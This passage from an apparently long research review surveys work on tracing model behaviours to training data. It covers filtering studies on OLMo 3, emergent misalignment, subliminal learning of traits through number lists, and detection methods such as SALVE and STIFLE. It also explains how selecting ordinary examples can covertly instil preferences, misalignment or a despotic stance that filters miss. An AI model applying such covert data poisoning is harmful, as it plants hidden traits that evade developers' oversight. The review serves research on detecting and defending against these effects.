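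The second test concerned "I hope it is correct", a phrase that Jiang and colleagues had linked to Tulu's maths data without retraining. The phrase appears in the answers to 93% of the two-part maths prompts in the data. When Murray and colleagues deleted it from those answers, the retrained model never used it. When they mixed altered and unaltered examples, the phrase's frequency varied with the mixture. This is strong evidence that the model learned the phrase from these examples.

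Both experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning. Later training on preferences and rewards strengthened some of Tulu's misplaced behaviours and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues could not predict which.

### When removing the data changes little

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They took a version of OLMo 3 7B that had finished general training but not post-training, and fine-tuned it on 25,000 example answers, about 1% of the original set. To save computing time, they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the rest fixed.

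They chose seven habits that became more common after fine-tuning: using bold type, presenting both sides, citing ethical theories, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's views, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each habit, they scored all the examples with a probe, EK-FAC, an activation-based method and a language-model judge. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and retrained the model.

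For every habit except refusal, removing the highest-scoring examples generally worked little better than removing random ones. Only about 50 answers, 0.2% of the examples, combined the word "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the 2,500 highest-scoring examples did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. One method seemed to make the model cite ethical theories less often, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on the other habits too.

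Rosser and Lee also ran two experiments that did not depend on the rankings. In the first, they deleted the bold markers from the training text, and the retrained model used bold type in just as many answers. In the second, they trained a model only on coding problems. It showed every habit except refusal, though bold type and validating feelings were less common than after training on the full mixture. Refusals returned when they added the examples that the probe or the judge had ranked highest for refusal.

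The failure doesn't mean that the scoring methods never work. In a planted test, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, which caused emergent misalignment. Each method then selected 6,000 examples to remove:

| Method | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
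| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The planted test was much easier than the real search because half the data were bad, all the bad examples came from one source on one subject, and each method could remove exactly as many examples as there were bad ones. Finding more of the bad examples also did not guarantee a better result. In the table, EK-FAC removed more of them than the activation method did but left twice as many misaligned answers. This may be because some bad examples affect the model more than others, or because results vary between training runs.

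### Elicited, spread out or missed

Rosser and Lee think the starting model had already learned most of these habits and that fine-tuning only brought them out. OLMo 3's earlier training included assistant-style text, such as Tulu 3's data. But the starting model was inconsistent, and only 14.5% of its answers were usable as an assistant's, compared with 49% after fine-tuning.

An increase in usable answers can by itself make a habit look new. Suppose the starting model leans liberal in 60% of its usable answers and in none of the others. The habit would then appear in 9% of all its answers before fine-tuning and 29% afterwards, even though it was just as common among the usable ones. Any examples that teach the model to answer properly would have this effect, including coding problems, so there would be no particular set of examples to remove to undo it.

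Several results fit this explanation. When Rosser and Lee counted only usable answers, or started the model's reasoning with "Okay", the model came closer to the fine-tuned model on all seven habits, and on some the difference disappeared. When they repeated part of the work with a version of OLMo 3 from before the assistant-style training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings, and training on narrow subjects reproduced the habits less fully. The contrast between bold type and "I hope it is correct" also fits. Bold type is common in earlier training text, so a model can use it without any examples in fine-tuning, whereas Tulu's phrase came almost entirely from one kind of maths answer.

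In an informal update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning combined, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team makes this claim only about Gemini, but it is another reason why searching a single stage of training can miss the cause.

The habits could also come from weak signals spread over all the examples. Removing any tenth of the data would then remove about a tenth of the cause, whichever examples a method selected. Weak signals would also explain why coding problems taught habits unrelated to code, and researchers have found other traits that pass through seemingly unrelated data. This explanation fits less well with the results from the earlier version of OLMo 3, where the choice of subject mattered more. The habit of validating feelings is puzzling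 under either explanation, because it seemed to be new in fine-tuning, yet filtering did not remove it.

Some of the failure may be due to the small setup. Each evaluation had 100 questions, and for a habit that appears in about half the answers, chance can produce a difference of 14 percentage points between two models that have the habit equally often. Smaller effects of filtering could easily have gone unnoticed. The judge's instructions were also a poor fit for some habits, because they listed signs such as deference and avoiding disagreement even when the habit was bold type. But the experiment that deleted the bold markers did not use the judge, so better instructions would not have changed its result.

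Studies agree more about refusal than about any other behaviour. Filtering the data changed it in Rosser and Lee's experiments, in Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 and in the study of Dolci by Bhalla and colleagues. In the preference data, the chosen and rejected answers often differed in whether they refused, which gave the probe a clear contrast. Luo and colleagues found little effect from deleting examples linked to refusal, but they deleted only 2.5% of the data.

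### What removal and retraining can prove

If removing the suspect examples reduces a behaviour clearly more than removing the same number of random examples, the suspect examples helped cause it in that training run. The random comparison is essential because removing any data can weaken a behaviour. In the planted test, removing random examples reduced misaligned answers by a quarter. A separate test of general ability is also necessary, because otherwise a model that has simply learned less will look like a success.

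If the behaviour stays the same after the examples are removed, they may still have been a cause. When two groups of examples are each enough to teach a phrase, removing one group changes nothing, and the effect appears only when both are removed. Researchers can test whether one group is enough by itself by adding it to a model trained without either, as Rosser and Lee did for refusal. Varying the number of examples, as Murray and colleagues did, is better still, because an accident of one training run is unlikely to produce a steady trend.

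A ranking without retraining is much weaker evidence, because some example always has the highest score. If the scores for 25,000 examples were normally distributed noise, the highest would typically be about four standard deviations above the average. Someone who reads the top ten examples will probably find something they have in common and mistake it for the cause. A useful control is to rank the same examples for a habit the model does not have, much as the team at Dartmouth Health tried to predict beer drinking from knee X-rays. If the top examples for that habit look just as convincing, the original ranking is no reason to suspect the data.

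## Signals that reading the data does not reveal

The usual way to trace a model's behaviour to its training data is to look for examples that resemble the behaviour. This can fail because a language model can acquire a trait from data that has no visible connection to it.

### Owls in lists of numbers

Developers often make cheaper versions of large models through distillation, in which they train one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, has written. In April 2026, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a student can pick up traits of the teacher that appear nowhere in the text. They call this subliminal learning.

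Researchers gave GPT-4.1 (the teacher) a system prompt telling it to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 (the student) on the answers, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students whose teacher had a favourite animal or tree named it over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

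Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find* reports that the team came across the effect by accident. A chatbot trained on flawed code began to behave like an internet troll, and when asked for random numbers it kept producing 666 and 420. The researchers removed such numbers and trained a second model on the remaining numbers, but that model also became misaligned.

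Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, describe several checks from the original study. Other language models could not identify the trait from the numbers. Neither could a model given hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt, so the trait appeared only when a model trained on the data. Shuffling the numbers within the answers destroyed the effect, which means the signal depends on their order and not just on which numbers are common.

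The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student are the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the original study found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in one open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Anna Sztyber-Betley, one of the study's authors, told Science in Poland that it is "a weak effect" and that not every paragraph of AI-generated text carries such a message.

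### Why the starting point matters

Cloud's team also proved that one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on a teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the data are about (as summarised by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*).

A short calculation for squared error shows why. Suppose that the teacher started from the student's weights and then changed by a small amount Δ. Let J describe how much the output for some input changes with each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. One step to reduce the squared difference, with a small step size η, changes the student's weights by

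step = η × JᵀJΔ

Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the step points towards the teacher:

Δ · step = η × ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. The argument requires the two models to start from the same weights, because otherwise the same J would not describe both.

The theorem concerns the weights as a whole, so it does not guarantee that a particular trait will move toward the teacher's. Suppose a student has two weights, one for numbers and one for owls, both at 0, and the teacher has both at 1. One training input multiplies the first weight by 1 and the second by −0.5, so the teacher's output is 0.5 and the student's is 0. The student's step is proportional to 0.5 for the first weight and −0.25 for the second. This step brings the student closer to the teacher overall but moves its owl weight away from the teacher's.

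The theorem also covers only one training step, while fine-tuning takes hundreds. It assumes that the teacher's weights were altered, but the owl teacher differed from the student only in its system prompt. The theorem therefore makes subliminal learning plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Egan and colleagues note that two later studies found that the trait can disappear if the system prompt differs between training and testing.

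### The teacher as a confounder

In the two-hospital example, the hospital affected both the scan and the diagnosis. Here, the instruction to love owls affects both the numbers the teacher writes and what it would say about animals. The dataset contains only the numbers, but a student that learns to reproduce the instruction's effect on them can also acquire the teacher's preference for owls.

The teacher shapes every example, but no example records the instruction. Even if the examples did record it, an analyst couldn't compute an odds ratio, because the instruction is the same throughout the dataset and there is no second group to compare. With a matching set of numbers from a neutral teacher, the analyst could train a dataset classifier, but that would show at most that the two sets differ, not that the difference has to do with owls.

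It is unclear whether the numbers have a meaning that someone could decode. Sztyber-Betley points out that the owl teacher often wrote 121, the number of the plate showing a snowy owl in *Birds of America*, and that the eagle teacher wrote 747, which is also the name of a Boeing aircraft. With so many possible associations, though, one can find a link for almost any number. Egan and colleagues found clearer traces when a teacher told to love lions continued lists of human names. The two names their language-model filter removed most often were Lionel and Leo. Students still acquired the preference from the names that remained.

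Hadley and Gultepe argue that the signal comes mostly from accidental links in the model's weights. They added random noise to the weights of two open models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the trait. They acknowledge that this does not prove noise carries the signal in an unaltered model.

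*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training a student on one teacher's data changed the probability of 30 possible answers. Data from a teacher told to prefer emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". The teacher's own trait gained most in only about 25% of 900 cases, compared with the 3% expected by chance. In all 30 experimental conditions, related traits gained more than unrelated ones, which accidental links alone would not explain. Someone testing a student for a suspected trait should therefore ask about similar traits too.

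### Ordinary examples that add up

A dataset can have a similar effect even if no teacher with the trait wrote any of it. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced such effects just by choosing examples from an existing preference dataset. Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with a system prompt s that describes the behaviour, such as "You really love owls". It gives each pair of answers the score

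score = [log P(chosen | prompt, s) − log P(rejected | prompt, s)] − [log P(chosen | prompt) − log P(rejected | prompt)]

If the chosen answer is twice as likely as the rejected one without the system prompt and three times as likely with it, the score is ln 3 − ln 2, or about 0.41. The method keeps the pairs with the highest scores.

The explanation rests on an approximation that earlier work had found to hold across many language models:

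log P(answer | prompt, s) ≈ ψ(prompt, answer) · φ(s)

Here ψ and φ turn texts into lists of about 10,000 numbers. The direction for a system prompt s is φ(s) minus the value of φ for an empty prompt. The score measures how far the difference between the chosen and rejected answers points in that direction. Most examples have nothing to do with owls, but nearly all of them point slightly along or against the owl direction.

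Suppose each of 100,000 training examples is an arrow of length 1, pointing in a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions. Along any one direction, an arrow typically extends about 0.01 forwards or backwards, and these amounts nearly cancel out over the whole set. Let one direction represent owls, and keep only the 10,000 arrows that extend furthest in it. Each extends only 0.0175 in that direction on average, but together they add up to 175. In any direction at right angles to it, the total is typically about 1. A model trained on all the kept examples would therefore be pushed strongly towards owls, even though a person reading any one of them would see almost nothing.

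The same explanation applies to the lists of numbers. Syla and Li (2026) explain in their lecture notes, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, that the owl teacher's answers are on average more likely with its system prompt than without it, so they also point slightly towards owls.

In the experiments that Shetty (2026) describes in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, the team used OLMo 2 7B to score the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a public preference dataset, and kept the top tenth. They removed examples directly related to the behaviour, including every mention of elephants in the elephant experiment, and trained models on the rest without the system prompt. A model trained to favour elephants compared personal finances to a garden and warned of "the elephant in the bushes". Models trained only on English examples began to answer in another language, such as Spanish. In a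 third test, the system prompt described a despot who wanted to subordinate humanity, and the trained model recommended punishing dissent harshly.

The despot case is weaker evidence of a hidden signal than the elephant and Spanish cases, because it is easy to confirm that no example mentions elephants or contains Spanish, but harder to be sure that none favours a ruthless answer.

Logit-linear selection is a way to create selection bias on purpose. Every example is genuine, and the association comes entirely from which examples the researchers kept. A filter that judges the content of one example at a time is therefore likely to miss the association.

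The selected data also affected models other than the one that scored it, whereas number lists mostly work only within one model. This is probably because different models represent ordinary text in similar ways but have their own accidental associations with numbers. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* supports this explanation by showing that normal-looking text can pass on a liking for New York City, the UK or Ronald Reagan to models from other families.

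### Predicting the effect with an untrained model

People are poor at predicting such side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning researchers ordinary-looking datasets that had changed a model's behaviour unexpectedly. The participants identified the side effect in 63% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A frontier language model scored 86% on the same datasets, so the examples contained clues that the participants had missed.

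Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict side effects from a model's activations instead. They run the untrained model on each training example, record its activations at the last token, and average them over the dataset. They then ask the untrained model test questions such as "What is your favourite animal?" while adding this average at every layer:

new activation = old activation + α × dataset average

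The forecast is the share of answers that name the suspected target. These are the results for the open model Qwen3-14B:

| Target | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

The forecast got the direction right for three of the four targets but badly underestimated Reagan. It got the direction wrong for New York City because fine-tuning of any kind almost eliminated that answer. Fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced it to 0.8%.

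Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the strongest expression of the target before the model became incoherent. Trying so many values makes it easy to find a rise. They treated changes below a threshold as no effect, but the threshold varied between models and tasks. Their method also requires the analyst to name the target in advance, so it can only test for targets the analyst already suspects.

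Some evidence suggests that the signal is real. With α at 1, the average of only four of the 8,747 Reagan examples raised the forecast from 9.4% to 15.6%, and reversing the sign lowered it to 6.8%. But since four examples were enough to show the signal, it is probably not a faint one spread over thousands. The Reagan texts may share a tone or style that the filters missed.

The forecast is cheap, at least. For the panda data, it took 449 seconds of computing time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning.

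### Activations and gradients

Hadley and Gultepe reached a seemingly opposite conclusion when they looked for animal preferences in number lists. Some of their teachers had a system prompt, and others had a steering vector, a direction added to the model's activations to make it favour an animal. To find the vector for cats, they recorded the model's activations for "Tell me about cat" and subtracted the average over 55 animals.

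They then ran the untrained model on the teachers' numbers and on numbers from a neutral teacher. The difference in activations showed no trace of the animal. The gradients, which show how training on the numbers would change the activations, pointed slightly towards the right steering vector, more clearly in Gemma than in Llama. When the teachers had a system prompt instead of a steering vector, their numbers left no recognisable trace in either the activations or the gradients.

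A gradient can contain information that activations lack. Activations reflect how the model represents a text, and a list of numbers doesn't activate the concept of owls. The gradient also depends on how the actual numbers differ from those the model predicted, and a teacher's influence appears in that difference. The signal was still too weak to read directly. Hadley and Gultepe found it by comparing the gradients with steering vectors they already had, and they say they would probably not have identified the animals otherwise.

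The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Three of Wang and colleagues' four targets used ordinary text, where activations can reflect style or subject matter. Only their panda data, which consist of number lists generated by a teacher with a system prompt, resemble what Hadley and Gultepe tested.

The two studies do disagree about the panda data, but their methods differ. Wang and colleagues added the whole average, including everything that lists of numbers have in common, while Hadley and Gultepe first subtracted the average for neutral numbers. Wang and colleagues also used larger models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters instead of 2 to 8 billion. Their ordinary numbers did not change the panda rate beyond the threshold, so the effect may be real. But subtracting the neutral average is a stricter test, and the panda result alone does not show that activations reveal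 a hidden preference. A fair test would use the same numbers and model for both methods, fix α in advance, and check many animals at once.

### Recovering the teacher's instructions

An analyst can also search for the system prompt that best explains the data, without a list of suspects. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, look for the prompt s that minimises

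average of −log P(answer | question, s)

With enough unfiltered data, the teacher's own prompt gives the lowest value, because no other prompt predicts the answers better. Trying every possible text is impossible, so their method, SALVE, works in three steps:

1. Replace the system prompt with 128 adjustable lists of numbers, and train only these until the model predicts the data as well as possible.
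2. Ask the model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the numbers into words.
3. Build the prompt sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best predict a sample of the data.

SALVE identified the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists generated by teacher models told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. Seven standard prompt-search methods never did. Hu and colleagues also used SALVE on data chosen by logit-linear selection and recovered prompts that described sycophancy or misalignment, even when a different model had scored the data.

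Numbers from a teacher with a system prompt therefore contain a recoverable signal, although Hadley and Gultepe found none in their gradients. SALVE also uses gradients, but it takes many steps and adjusts a prompt, and a prompt is also what influenced the teacher. The two teams also tested different models.

SALVE sometimes identified the teacher's trait even when students trained on the data did not acquire it. A positive result is therefore evidence about the teacher, but not necessarily about what a student will do. The mathematical argument also depends on the trait coming from a system prompt, so it doesn't cover a teacher whose trait came from its weights.

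### What several datasets have in common

Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, compares several datasets from the same teacher. If the teacher wrote summaries, code and lists of minerals, the skills required differ, but any trait of the teacher should influence all three. The method fine-tunes the same base model separately on each dataset and records how the weights change. It then computes

û ∝ S⁻¹ × Δ̄

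Here Δ̄ is the average weight change, S is the covariance matrix that describes how the changes vary between datasets, and û is the estimated direction of the trait. If the directions are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose that there are only two directions, one for the trait and one for a skill:

| Dataset | Change in trait | Change in skill |
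|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 4 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Average divided by variance | 100 | 1 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill, but û points almost entirely towards the trait.

Egan and colleagues prove that û approximates the trait under three assumptions. The trait must push every weight change in the same direction, and more consistently than any skill does. The trait's strength must not rise or fall with the strength of the skills. The datasets must also vary enough that their individual peculiarities average out.

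Lin and colleagues trusted the feature whose link with the label stayed the same across sources, whereas STIFLE treats such consistency as grounds for suspicion. Both approaches need outside knowledge of how the data was produced, in this case that one teacher wrote all the datasets.

### STIFLE's results and limits

Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with ten kinds of data, including numbers, code, names, minerals, news summaries and solutions to maths problems. For each test, they estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from a model trained on the tenth. In every task where they measured performance, removing the direction at some strength eliminated the animal preference without harming performance.

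An analyst can discover what the direction represents by exaggerating it. When Egan and colleagues pushed a model far enough along û, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions such as "What is the capital of France?" Pushing further made the output incoherent. Unlike Wang and colleagues' forecast, this method can reveal a trait that nobody suspected.

The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no harmful trait. That direction might represent a harmless habit, such as giving short answers, so someone has to amplify the direction and judge the effect.

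If the trait helps with the tasks, STIFLE can't separate it from the skills. It can also miss a trait that affects the datasets unevenly. Egan and colleagues consider the second limitation fairly harmless, since a student would not acquire such a trait reliably. But a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, can be rare and still dangerous, so their argument is less reassuring in that case. They did not test backdoors, and every teacher in their experiments had the same kind of system prompt for all ten tasks.

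STIFLE also works on weight changes, so it can't assess a dataset before any training. The developer needs several datasets from one teacher and a separate training run for each. Egan and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps each run small, so a developer could do these runs as trials before full post-training.
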